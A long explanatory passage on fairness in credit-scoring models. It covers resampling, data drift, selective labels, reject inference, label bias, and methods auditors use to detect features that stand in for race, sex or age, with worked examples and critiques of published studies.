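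Linear models then labelled women as defaulters much more often. The worst case was a simple neural network trained with SMOTE, where the shares of men and women labelled as likely defaulters differed by 24 percentage points and the shares of actual defaulters caught differed by 26. XGBoost and a non-linear support vector machine hardly changed.

The design probably explains much of this. Increasing the number of defaults among single women with a high school education from 154 to 5,000 multiplies their apparent odds of default by about 32. A tree can confine that increase to people with all three traits, but a linear model has one weight per trait, so it spreads the increase to everyone who is single or has a high school education. Consistent with this, the importance rank of high school education in the logistic regression rose from 27th to 2nd.

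Tunc rebalanced the classes, whereas Porphirio and colleagues gave one subgroup a false default rate, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The result from Porphirio and colleagues is a warning for a lender that tries to help a small group by adding artificial defaults from that group alone, since the model will learn that its members are bad risks.

Yalcin and colleagues studied both kinds of imbalance together. In their fraud data, 4.3% of people were aged 50 or over, and 3.5% of this group committed fraud, against 1.0% of younger people. They trained several models on four versions of the data: the original, one with equal numbers of older and younger people, one with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest records, and one balanced in both ways. They measured fairness as the share of older people flagged as fraudulent divided by the share of younger people flagged, so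 1 means equal treatment.

With only the age groups balanced, all but one of the models still flagged nobody. The exception, a simple probability model named naive Bayes, flagged older people twice as often as younger ones. With fraud balanced as well, the standard models' ratios were between 1.14 and 1.22.

These figures are less encouraging than they look. According to the study, the test data kept their original mix, but logistic regression had an accuracy of 76% and was right about 77% of the people it flagged. If 1.1% of cases were fraud, a model that accurate would be right about only 3% of those it flagged. The standard models must have been tested on balanced data, in which half of each age group had committed fraud. Balancing removes the difference in fraud rates between age groups, which makes a ratio near 1 much easier to reach.

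Yalcin and colleagues then searched for the best mix for each model by varying how far they evened out the age groups, the share of fraud, and the difference in fraud rates between the age groups. No single mix was best for every model. The random forest did best with fraud fully balanced and the age groups almost unchanged. Logistic regression did best with the share of fraud unchanged and the age groups about halfway to equal.

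The tuned random forest had a ratio of 1.00 on the first test. On a much larger test with the natural mix, the ratio was 0.58, meaning the model flagged older people little more than half as often as younger ones. The first test had only about 1,000 records, which would include roughly 43 older people and 11 cases of fraud. A perfect ratio on a sample that small could easily be luck, and lenders face the same risk when they tune a model for fairness on a few defaults.

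The method worked better on 15,420 vehicle insurance claims, 6% of them fraudulent, where the tuned random forest had a ratio of 0.92 between the sexes on the larger test. The "fraud" cases in the third dataset, which is presented as credit card fraud, are probably borrowers with payment difficulties, because its 307,511 records, 8.07% positive rate and field names match public loan-default data from the lender Home Credit. With both classes and sexes balanced, the random forest treated men and women alike on this dataset, with a ratio of 0.99, but it told defaulters from repayers rather badly, with 61% accuracy on balanced data where guessing would get 50%.

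The review by Intharah and colleagues adds five studies that compared gaps between groups with and without oversampling. Four found no harm and one found mixed effects. But the studies came from a search of PubMed, a database of medical research, and flagging a patient for treatment has different consequences from refusing an applicant credit. The review also sampled published applications of SMOTE and related methods. Of the 110 available in full, 46 resampled the whole dataset before setting aside test records. Their test data therefore contain artificial cases built from the training data, which make the model look better than it is. Only two of the 110 checked calibration, the property that resampling is most likely to damage.

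## How training data drift and feed back over time

A lender can correct its scores perfectly for resampling and still misjudge applicants, because its training data describe the past. If it follows each loan for 12 months before recording an outcome, as Zhao and Cochran did, even its newest training loans are a year old. By then the overall default rate may have changed, or a feature may predict default differently. The lender also shapes its own data, because it sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approved.

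In *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) use "label shift" for a change in the default rate when the distribution of features among defaulters and among repayers in each group stays the same. They use "concept shift" for a change in the link between features and default. Most real changes combine several types, but separating them helps because they need different repairs.

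### When the overall default rate moves

A recession raises the default rate. A payment holiday, which lets borrowers pause their instalments, temporarily lowers the recorded rate because paused payments don't count as missed. If defaulters and repayers otherwise look the same as before, the model still ranks borrowers correctly, but its estimates of their odds of default are all off by the same factor. The lender can then correct every score with the same adjustment, like the one that undoes resampling.

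Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, looked for this pattern at LendingClub, an American online lender. They trained models on 134,804 loans from 2013, of which 15.6% defaulted, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016, of which 23.3% defaulted. The models ranked 2016 borrowers by risk about as well as 2013 borrowers, and models trained on 2016 loans did little better. The predicted risks were inaccurate, but a single adjustment to match the 2016 default rate removed much of the error. If the whole change were of this type, a borrower with a predicted risk of 10% would have had an actual risk of about 15%.

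The audit could have missed smaller changes in what the features meant. Shoeibi and colleagues tested it by introducing artificial changes into the 2016 data, relabelling between 1.5% and 9.2% of loans by a rule based on debt-to-income ratio and credit score. The audit detected only the larger changes. The adjustment also used the 2016 default rate, which a lender would not have known when it made those loans. Because the audit compared years and loan purposes rather than protected groups, it can't show whether one adjustment suited all of those groups.

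### A recession that hits one group harder

Suppose a portfolio has equal numbers of borrowers from groups A and B, and everyone within a group has the same risk. At first 3% of group A and 5% of group B default, and the model predicts both rates correctly. Then a downturn hits the industries where most of group B works. Group B's default rate rises to 9% while group A's stays at 3%, so the pooled rate rises from 4% to 6%.

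The lender sees only the pooled rate. The odds of default are 0.04/0.96 = 0.0417 at 4% and 0.06/0.94 = 0.0638 at 6%, so it multiplies everyone's odds by 1.53:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the training data | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Default rate now | 3% | 9% | 6% |
| Prediction after the correction | 4.5% | 7.5% | 6% |

With 1,000 borrowers in each group, the model predicts about 45 defaults in group A and 75 in group B, but 30 and 90 occur. Both totals are 120, so a check on the whole portfolio would miss that the model overstates group A's risk by half and understates group B's by a sixth. If the lender loses the full sum on each default and sets interest to cover expected losses, group A's borrowers pay £15 too much on a £1,000 loan and group B's pay £15 too little. With a 4% cutoff, the lender would now refuse all of group A, although its risk has not changed.

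The correct fix would leave group A's odds alone and multiply group B's by 1.88, but a lender that doesn't know who belongs to which group cannot do that. Retraining the model on recent loans without group labels would help, but partly by strengthening proxies. Group B's extra risk (c in the earlier linear formula) has grown from 2 to 6 percentage points. If a feature reveals the group as clearly as the supermarket did (δ = 0.6), the weight it gets as a proxy rises from 1.2 to 3.6 points, although the feature itself has not changed. The model would then overestimate the risk of group A members who share the feature.

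Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out which fairness measures survive this sort of change. If the lender leaves its model and cutoff alone, it goes on approving the same share t of each group's repayers and the same share f of its defaulters. The equal opportunity difference therefore stays the same, and so does the AUC within each group. The approval rate changes, because it depends on the group's default rate q:

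approval rate = (1 − q) × t + q × f

Suppose a model approves 90% of borrowers who would repay (t) and 40% of those who would default (f) in both groups. If group B's default rate rises from 5% to 9%, its approval rate falls from 87.5% to 85.5%, and the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.99 to 0.97. The default rate among its approved borrowers nearly doubles, from 2.3% to 4.2%, while group A's stays at 1.4%. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model with equal approval rates in one period cannot keep them equal in another unless the groups' default rates change in one particular proportion. A lender that equalized approvals on old loans should therefore expect a gap to reopen.

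A lender that corrects its scores can change the equal opportunity difference, which is the gap between groups in the share of good applicants approved. If the lender still approves predicted risks of up to 10%, the correction in effect moves the cutoff, and the gap can widen.

A lender can also use the formula to estimate new default rates before recent loans have had time to default. Suppose the model refuses 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers, and the share of group B it refuses rises from 12.5% to 14.5%. Group B's estimated default rate is then q = (14.5 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 9%. Asiaee and Aryan use the same reasoning to estimate each group's default rate from new applicants alone. The lender needs to know each applicant's group, and the estimate will be wrong if defaulters no longer resemble past defaulters.

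### When a feature changes its meaning

Suppose 200 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers have a returned direct debit and 10% of them default, while 2.5% of the other 800 do. Banks then start retrying failed payments a few hours later. Half of the 200 had only been waiting for their wages, so their payments now go through, and none of them default. The overall default rate is still 4%, but the 100 people who still have returned payments default at 20% and the other 900 at 2.2%.

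Suppose that, after default risks change, a lender's old model predicts a 10% default rate for 100 borrowers and 2.5% for another 900. That adds up to 32.5 defaults, but 40 occur. If the lender corrects the total by raising everyone's odds by the same factor, the predictions become about 12% and 3.1%, and the prediction for the 900 is now further from their true risk. The lender has to retrain on loans made since the change, and it may have to wait a year for their outcomes.

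*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) tracks fairness through both kinds of change, using synthetic data for 2015 to 2024. John describes the data as built to mirror real economic and demographic changes, and leaves tests on real banking data for future work. In a simulated recession in 2020 and 2021, unemployment jumps from about 5% to over 15%. The default rate climbs from about 15% in 2015 to over 23% in 2024.

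For each year, John trained an XGBoost model on all earlier data and tested it on that year. The AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, so the ranking showed little sign of drift. The gap in favourable predictions between racial groups ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points, and the equal opportunity difference ranged from about 1 to 8. Both changed most during the simulated recession, when employment had more influence on the predictions. John then recalibrated the model by group, adjusting cutoffs or reweighting features where gaps appeared. The average gap in favourable predictions fell by 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 3.5), and the AUC did not change.

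The unchanged AUC is weak evidence that this did no harm, because moving a group's cutoff never affects the AUC. The gaps in approval rates are also hard to interpret. John counted people as likely defaulters only above a 50% risk, and the models' F1 scores were mostly below 0.07, so they probably caught fewer than one defaulter in twenty. When a model approves nearly everyone, approval rates can't differ much between groups.

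### Learning only from approved applicants

Selective labels can keep a lender's estimate of risk wrong even if nothing outside the lender changes. Suppose 6% of applicants who earn their income from several casual employers would default, and the lender accepts applicants with up to a 10% risk of default. It has made only 20 loans to such people, and three defaulted, so it estimates their risk at 15% and refuses them all. Refused applicants add no repayment data, so when the lender retrains its model a year later, it has the same 20 loans and gets the same 15%.

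An underestimate of risk corrects itself. If none of the 20 had defaulted, the lender would have approved more of these applicants, and their loans would have shown the true default rate. With 20 loans and a true rate of 6%, the chance of three or more defaults is about one in nine. With 500 loans, the chance of a default rate above 10% is negligible. Lasting overestimates of risk therefore mostly affect small groups and people with unusual accounts. A real model would pool them with similar borrowers, which reduces the effect but may not remove it. If casual work is more common in one protected group, even a model that doesn't use group membership will refuse more of its members.

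Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that retrained its model on approved loans after each of 500 rounds of artificial applicants. Evaluated on those loans, the model appeared to accept people with a default rate of only 1.4%. The default rate was 21% among the people it accepted from a sample of all applicants.

Selective labels also make fairness hard to measure. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that among people the lender approved, the approval rate of good applicants is 100% in every group, so the equal opportunity difference is always zero. They simulated a market, based on real credit score data, in which a borrower's score from 1 to 10 rises by one after a repayment and falls by one after a default. Three algorithms designed to limit unfairness, but given outcomes only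 for approved applicants, had true gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points, compared with 38 for an algorithm that only maximized profit and 5 for one given everyone's true outcome.

Valdrighi and colleagues' own algorithm reached 3 points without seeing the hidden outcomes. It predicts how refused applicants would have repaid, and it gives uncertain applicants some chance of approval so that the predictions rest on evidence. The simulated lender's funds, which started at 1,000, averaged about 1,250 with this algorithm, compared with about 1,625 with the profit-maximizing one.

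### Guessing the outcomes of refused applicants

Lenders have long used reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid and adds the estimates to the training data. The crudest version counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. Hard cutoff augmentation scores refused applicants with the existing model and labels everyone above a chosen risk level as a defaulter. Parcelling groups them into score bands and labels a share of each band as defaulters, usually a larger share than among approved borrowers with similar scores. Reweighting, a related method, gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones instead of estimating outcomes for refused applicants.

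Kozodoi and colleagues could check these methods against real outcomes, because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Some 66% of them defaulted, compared with 39% of its 39,579 ordinary borrowers. The last column shows the default rate when each model accepts its safest applicants, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%:

| Method | AUC | Default rate among those accepted |
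|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Their method leaves out the refused applicants who differ most from approved borrowers, because a model's guesses about them are least reliable, and those most like approved borrowers, because they add little. Of the rest, it labels only those about whom a simple model is confident. The gain is modest. They found it more useful to correct how lenders evaluate models. Testing on approved loans alone misjudged the AUC by about 0.12. Including refused applicants, drawing random outcomes for them according to their predicted risk, and averaging over many draws reduced the error to about 0.01.

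Reject inference can't supply information the lender never collected. It labels refused applicants using a model trained on approved borrowers, so the model's mistakes about a group go back into the training data as if they were evidence. Parcelling adds a guess about how much riskier refused applicants are. If a lender used to refuse group B too readily, group B's refused applicants include more good borrowers than group A's, and applying the same guess to both groups will overstate the risk of group B's. If staff overrode the scores for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment, no feature explains those refusals.

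Guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid can also distort a fairness audit. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated repayment rate equals the share of the group refused times the average prediction error among those refused. Suppose the model understates refused applicants' repayment by 10 percentage points in both groups, and the lender refuses 20% of group A and 60% of group B. The estimate is then 2 points too low for group A and 6 points too low for group B, so the audit finds a 4-point difference that does not exist.

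### When approval harms the borrower

The direct remedy is to lend to some people the model would refuse and see whether they repay. At Monedo, about 1,300 of the 1,967 randomly approved borrowers defaulted, which harmed them as well as the lender. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a model adapted from 2018 work by Liu and colleagues. In it, an applicant's credit score rises after a repayment, falls after a default and does not change after a refusal, so approval can be worse than refusal for someone unlikely to repay.

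The risk at which this happens depends on how far scores move. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, tried gains of 8 to 20 points for repaying and losses of 16 to 40 for defaulting. With a gain of 8 and a loss of 40, approval raises someone's expected score only if

(1 − p) × 8 > p × 40

which means a default risk p below 8/48, or 17%. With a gain of 20 and a loss of 16, the limit is 56%. Monedo's random borrowers would have lost points on average under either setting. A lender that breaks even at 10% still has some room, because applicants with risks between 10% and 17% would gain on average under both, although the lender would lose money on them.

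A credit score is a narrow measure of harm because it leaves out the debt, what the loan paid for, and what people do after a refusal. She and colleagues note that a refused applicant may apply elsewhere, and that repeated credit checks can also lower the score.

FairSense simulates how such effects build up. In the lending study, She and colleagues started with credit score data for Black and white Americans, let a simulated lender make decisions, updated the borrowers' scores and repeated the process. They ran 768 combinations of settings and recorded 6,844 simulated histories. The gap in approval rates grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points between the first step and the last. In about 17% of the combinations, the average increase was at least 10 points.

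The lender's decision rule accounted for 77% of the variation in how much the score gap between groups grew. The gap grew less under a rule that maximized profit than under one that aimed to approve equal shares of each group's good applicants. This is probably because the second rule approves riskier applicants from the lower-scoring group, more of whom then default and lose points. The assumed cost of a default to the lender, alone and in combination with the rule, explained another 17%. The number of points lost after a default explained less than 3%.

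These results don't show that the profit rule is fairer overall. She and colleagues measured how much the gap grew, so a rule that started with a wide gap and kept it would do well. Valdrighi and colleagues measured the gap itself, though only among good applicants, and their profit-maximizing lender did badly. She and colleagues did not validate their simulation against real borrowers. They point out that Liu and colleagues' mathematical analysis agrees with it, but that analysis used the same credit score data.

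### When the record of default is wrong

Label bias is systematic error in recorded defaults that differs by group. Payment holidays could cause it. Suppose 6% of borrowers in each of two groups get into serious difficulty. In group A, a third of those struggling borrowers ask for a payment holiday and get one, so the lender records a default rate of 4%. Nobody in group B asks, so the lender records 6%. A model trained on these records learns that group B is 2 percentage points riskier.

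This false difference enters the linear formula as c, just as a real one would, and a blind model picks it up as c·δ. In the British data, a flag for accounts that look like a woman's had an estimated δ of 0.55. If the two groups were men and women, such a flag could carry 1.1 of the 2 points, while a feature that barely reveals sex would carry almost none.

Because defaults are rare, a few recording mistakes can distort a group's default rate. If 4% of a group default and the lender wrongly records 2% of the repayers as defaulters, the group's recorded rate rises to 5.9%. Testing on new loans won't expose the mistake if the lender records their outcomes in the same way.

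### How strong proxies amplify label bias

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports an experiment on seven datasets, including one of German loans but none of bank transactions. The researchers relabelled a share of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes in the training data, such as repaid loans, as bad ones, and left the test data unchanged. They then measured the equal opportunity difference, which is the gap between groups in how often the model correctly predicted a good outcome.

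They measured the strength of proxies by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from all the other features, and they call its AUC the sAUC. These are the results for logistic regression on the tables of data and neural networks on the medical images:

| Data and groups compared | sAUC | Gap, original labels (points) | Gap, 20% relabelled | Gap, all relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
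| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Income, married and unmarried | 0.989 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Local crime rates, white and other | 0.985 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, men and women | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, lighter and darker skin | 0.895 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| German loans, over 25 and younger | 0.794 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending, white and Black defendants | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
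| Employment, white and other | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The four comparisons with an sAUC above 0.9 ended with the widest gaps. These datasets differ in many other ways, so the researchers also weakened the proxies within a dataset. They removed the feature most strongly correlated with the protected characteristic, retrained the model, and repeated this until the remaining features could no longer predict the group. As the sAUC fell, the gap grew more slowly with label bias in the employment data and in the income data for men and women.

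A smaller gap between groups does not always mean less harm. With weak proxies, the model can't separate the people whose outcomes the researchers relabelled from others who resemble them, so it lowers its predictions for both. In the German loan, reoffending and employment data, members of the advantaged group with good outcomes also received lower predictions, which kept the gap down.

The loan result is the least certain because the German dataset has only 1,000 loans. Each test used about 100 of them, including roughly 11 to young people who repaid. The gap with the original labels varied by 13 points from run to run, so the rise from 7 to 10 points means little, but the rise to 25 is statistically significant.

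Leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data mattered much less, significantly widening the gap in only two of the eight comparisons. With 20% of the labels changed, excluding the group gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight, although most of those differences were within the noise. The researchers warn against using this as a reason to neglect inclusion. The experiment also kept the group in the test data, whereas a lender that has never lent to a group has no outcomes with which to test its model on that group.

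Kim and colleagues' models predicted sex from British bank records with an AUC of 0.832 to 0.917. This is close to the 0.935 of the income data, where relabelling 20% of the women with good outcomes raised the gap between groups from 8 to 21 points. A lender would probably mislabel far fewer than 20% of its good borrowers, so the effect on a real credit model could be much smaller. The researchers advise developers to compare several definitions of the outcome before choosing one. For instance, a lender could train one model that counts only missed payments as defaults and another that also counts payment holidays, then check whether the gap changes.

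## Testing whether features stand in for a protected characteristic

To measure how much of a feature's weight comes from group differences, an auditor has to know which group each borrower belongs to. American auditors usually lack this information because federal law, to prevent discrimination, generally bars lenders from recording the race, ethnicity or sex of people who apply for credit other than mortgages. Auditors usually infer race from each applicant's name and address instead.

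### Inferring race from a name and an address

The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), came out of health research, where records often lacked race too. It has three steps:

1. Look up what share of people with the applicant's surname belong to each racial group, usually in census tables.
2. For each group, find the share of its total population that lives in the applicant's neighbourhood.
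3. Multiply the two figures for each group, then divide by the sum over all groups, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In symbols:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / Σ P(group′ | surname) × P(area | group′)

Suppose a country has 40 million Black people, 200 million white people and nobody else. The applicant's neighbourhood has 4,000 Black residents and 2,000 white ones.

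| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 30% | 70% |
| Share of the group living in this neighbourhood | 0.010% | 0.001% |
| Product | 0.0030% | 0.0007% |
| Probability | 81% | 19% |

The combined probability that the person is Black is higher than either the surname (30% Black) or the neighbourhood (67% Black) suggests alone. The surname raises the probability because Black people make up only 17% of the country. In a neighbourhood with 500 Black residents and 5,500 white ones, the same surname would give a probability of 16%.

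A newer version adds first names. Auditors can use the probabilities as weights, or label each person with their most likely group. With labels, all people with this surname in the second neighbourhood are labelled white, although about one in six of them is Black. The method also assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within a racial group, which is false when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

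### How inferred race distorts an audit

The CFPB relied on inferred race in a series of car loan cases, starting in 2013 with Ally Bank, which had to pay customers $80 million. Republican staff on a House committee called the method "junk science". In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) measured how misleading the method can be, using 1.85 million registered voters in North Carolina, whose records include self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They estimated the gaps in premiums between racial groups first with reported race and then with race inferred from names and location.

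The labels were right for 81% of voters, but they put nearly a third of Black voters in the white group. Mislabelling like this should shrink the measured gap. Black voters' premiums were on average $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. If everyone paid the average for their reported race, people labelled Black would pay only $2.08 more than white voters, because about a fifth of them are white. People labelled white would pay $0.37 more than white voters, because about a tenth of them are Black. The gap between the two labels would be $1.71. The gap that the auditor would actually have found was $3.42:

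| Gap with white voters, per month | Reported race | Expected from mislabelling alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Inferred race overstated the Black–white gap by 29% and understated the Hispanic–white and Asian–white gaps. After Xin and colleagues controlled for age, sex, and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, it still overstated the Black–white gap by 31% ($2.27 instead of $1.74), but the other two gaps were nearly right.

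The likely reason is that the errors depend on where people live. The method tends to assign people to the largest group in their area, so it often labels a Black voter in a mostly white ZIP code as white. The inferred labels are therefore more closely tied to neighbourhood than actual race is. Neighbourhood strongly affects the premium, which in this dataset varies only by ZIP code, age and sex.

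Location probably matters less in most lending data, so the 29% may not carry over to loans, and the direction may not either. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies in which inferred race exaggerated the gaps and a study of loan approvals in which it understated them. An auditor therefore can't correct a measured gap by assuming that the real one is always larger or always smaller.

Many card payments in bank records are to shops near the customer's home. The inferred race label also depends on neighbourhood, so a feature that flags payments to a local supermarket will look more closely tied to race than it is.

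### Trying the tests on two known cases

The two invented examples used earlier to define a proxy are a good trial for the auditor's tests, because the right answers are known. The supermarket is a pure proxy and returned direct debits are not one, although the lender approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B in both cases. If the auditor knows everyone's true group, the tests give these results:

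| Test | Supermarket (a proxy) | Returned payments (not a proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the group from the feature | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.80 |
| Add the group to the default model | Feature's weight falls from 3.6 points to 0 | Weight stays at 6 points |
| Drop the feature and retrain | AUC for default falls from 0.57 to 0.50, and the gap closes | AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50, and the gap closes |
| Compare the feature's average effect on predicted risk by group | 2.2 points higher in group A | 3.6 points higher in group A |
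| Give every applicant the same value, without retraining | Gap closes | Gap closes |

Only adding the group to the model separates the two cases. The other tests can still help an auditor decide where to look.

### Predicting the characteristic from the features

The simplest test is to train a model to predict the protected characteristic from the lender's features, then test it on people it wasn't trained on. To check that its score beats chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the group labels at random, retrain the model each time and compare the scores. A score well above chance means the features carry information about the group, as the British bank records did for sex, but the credit model may not use that information.

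The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports the results of this test, which researchers ran for Mastercard. Mastercard's models predict how much cardholders will spend in various industries so that banks can target their offers, and they are not trained on demographic data. Using 20 spending features for a million synthetic customers, XGBoost predicted whether a customer was over or under 40 with 72.13% accuracy, and sex with 59.64%. The researchers concluded that both characteristics had "strong dependencies" with the other features.

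The figures don't support this for age. The larger age group made up 72.09% of the test data, and XGBoost classified only 88 more of the 199,223 people correctly than a model that put everyone in that group would have. It found fewer than 1% of the smaller group. Accuracy is misleading here for the same reason it is when defaults are rare. An AUC might have shown that the features reveal more about age than the accuracy suggests, but the team did not report one. For sex, the features improved accuracy by about four percentage points over the 55.6% that always guessing the larger group would have achieved. With so many customers, that is far more than chance would produce, but it is a weak signal.

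*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* applied the test to data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, predicting sex with logistic regression and XGBoost. The models were trained with three rebalancing methods, with and without demographic features such as age and marital status. The best AUC was 0.65. According to the abstract, this came from "purely non-sensitive and financial features", but according to the results section, age and marital status raised the AUC, so the AUC for financial data alone is probably lower.

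With an AUC of 0.65, men's and women's scores overlap a lot. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between the two averages would flag about 61% of women and 39% of men. About 60% of these customers were women, so this flag would have a δ of about 0.2, compared with 0.55 for the flag built from British bank records. The first flag could bring only about a third as much of any difference in risk between women and men into the model.

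The researchers also trained models to predict default. These models scored close to ideal on three fairness measures, including the adverse impact ratio, but the researchers argue that the measures did not detect a hidden bias. The models' accuracy was only 76% to 78%, and about 22% of the customers defaulted. A model that predicted repayment for everyone would be just as accurate and would get perfect scores on all three measures. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the models were fair, though the AUC of 0.65 is not strong evidence of bias either.

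Hurlin and colleagues tested models of default on the same dataset and found that only XGBoost and a neural network approved men and women at significantly different rates. They take the results as a sign that sex has little correlation with default among these customers. If so, even if a model could infer sex from the features, using it would barely improve its predictions of default.

### Adding the group and re-estimating the weights

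Economists at the Federal Reserve ran the more demanding test in 2010. To get demographic data, they matched the credit bureau files of 301,536 Americans to Social Security records, which include sex, date of birth and, for most people, race or ethnicity. They then built a scoring model the way the industry does. An algorithm chose about 10 to 15 of 312 candidate features for each of three groups of borrowers (those with few accounts, those with serious past problems and everyone else). The model predicted who would fall 90 days behind within 18 months, and its scores closely matched two commercial scores.

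Next, they re-estimated the weights in eight "demographically neutral" settings. In some, they included group effects in the model, and in others they trained it on one group only. They then scored everyone as members of the same group. If a feature had been standing in for race, its weight would change, and so would the scores of the people it had helped or harmed.

Neutralizing race or sex changed each group's average score by less than 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. Letting the algorithm choose the features again in each neutral setting also made little difference. The economists found little or no evidence that the features acted as proxies for race, ethnicity or sex, though scores still differed substantially between racial groups.

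The result was different for age, where the feature responsible was the average age of a person's credit accounts, which tends to be higher for older people. For borrowers without serious past problems, the difference in weight between the account ages most common among people over 62 and those most common among people under 30 was 0.72 in the original model and about 0.97 in the age-neutral ones. By the linear formula, which is only approximate here, the borrowed weight was about −0.25, so the feature looked less important than it was. A plausible reason is that a short credit history is a worse sign in a 60-year-old than in a 25-year-old, and a model without age as an input averages the two.

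The proxy effect therefore slightly lowered older people's scores and raised younger people's. It also helped recent immigrants, whose American credit files are short. The economists thought the effect was too small to justify banning the feature, which predicts default well, or collecting age data to correct for the effect.

The result does not show that bank transactions are free of proxies. The files dated from 2003 and 2004 and contained no details such as where someone bought groceries or whether they donated to a mosque. The model also had few features and a simple form, while XGBoost can combine thousands of features in ways that reveal the group. XGBoost has no single weight per feature to compare, but an auditor can use the method the Federal Reserve economists applied to scores. The auditor trains a model with the group as an input, predicts everyone's risk as if they belonged to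 the same group, and compares the results with those of the model trained without the group.

The test works much less well with inferred demographics, because labels that are wrong for some people control for only part of the difference between the groups and can therefore hide a proxy. Suppose the auditor in the supermarket example has labels that are wrong at random for 20% of each group. Adding them to a linear model cuts the supermarket's weight only from 3.6 points to 2.6, so nearly three quarters of the weight would seem independent of group membership, when none of it is. Even if the labels were right 94% of the time, as the credit bureau in Zhao and Cochran's study estimates for its own inferences, 1.1 points would remain.

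### Dropping a feature and retraining

An auditor can also remove a feature, retrain the model and compare how much accuracy it loses with how much the gap between groups shrinks. If the gap shrinks and accuracy stays the same, the lender has little reason to keep the feature.

But a lender that kept every feature that improves accuracy would keep the supermarket feature, which does so by revealing group membership. A better version of the test measures accuracy within each group. The supermarket feature has an AUC of exactly 0.5 in both groups, while returned payments have an AUC of 0.56 in group A and 0.60 in group B.

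Removing a feature can also make it look less important than it is, because the model may rely on a similar feature instead. The Federal Reserve economists removed each feature in turn and found that scores for racial groups and for each sex generally moved by a point or less. That could mean that no single feature mattered much to those groups' scores, or that the remaining features supplied much of the same information as the missing one.

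Hurlin and colleagues saw this problem in the German dataset of 1,000 loans. One of their decision trees approved men and women at significantly different rates, although sex was not an input. They removed one feature at a time and retrained the tree. It still failed the fairness test when they removed credit history, savings or the purpose of the loan. Removing the status of the applicant's bank account cut the AUC from 0.839 to 0.673, and removing the length of the loan cut it to 0.802.

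### Comparing importance scores between groups

Importance scores show how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. SHAP, a popular method, takes the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. In the supermarket example, the average predicted risk is 7%, so for a shopper with a predicted risk of 8.8%, the supermarket contributes +1.8 percentage points. An auditor can average each feature's contributions separately for women and men and look for features that raise predicted risk for one group and lower it for the other.

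*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* compared SHAP scores in this way. Education affected predictions more for men, while marital status and age affected them more for women. The largest difference was for age (t = −6.98). The researchers concluded that the model relied on different signals for men and women.

A t-statistic measures how unlikely a difference is to be due to chance, and for a difference of a given size, it grows with the number of people. If the researchers calculated it over all 30,000 customers, a value of 7 corresponds to a difference of only about 0.08 standard deviations. A difference could also arise because men and women in the data have different ages, even if the model treats everyone of the same age alike.

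This kind of comparison can also rank features in the wrong order. In the table above, returned payments show a larger difference between the groups than the supermarket does, although only the supermarket is a proxy. The difference depends on how strongly the feature affects predictions and how unevenly it is spread between the groups, and neither shows where the feature's weight comes from.

### Finding the features behind a failed test

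Hurlin and colleagues' own method leaves the model as it is. The first step is a statistical test of whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. In the example that introduced the fairness measures, the lender approves 400 of 500 people in group A and 300 of 500 in group B. If approval had nothing to do with group, we would expect 350 approvals and 150 refusals in each. The test takes the four differences between actual and expected numbers, squares each, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results:

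2 × 50²/350 + 2 × 50²/150 = 47.6

By chance alone, the figure would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this model fails the test. The same approach can test approval rates among people who repaid, or default rates among people with similar scores.

The result depends heavily on the number of applicants. With the same approval rates but only 25 people in each group, the figure is 2.4, and the model passes despite a gap of 20 percentage points. With 50,000 in each group, a model with a gap of half a point (80% against 79.5%) would fail. A lender with few applicants from a group could pass with a large gap, so the auditor should also look at the size of the gap.

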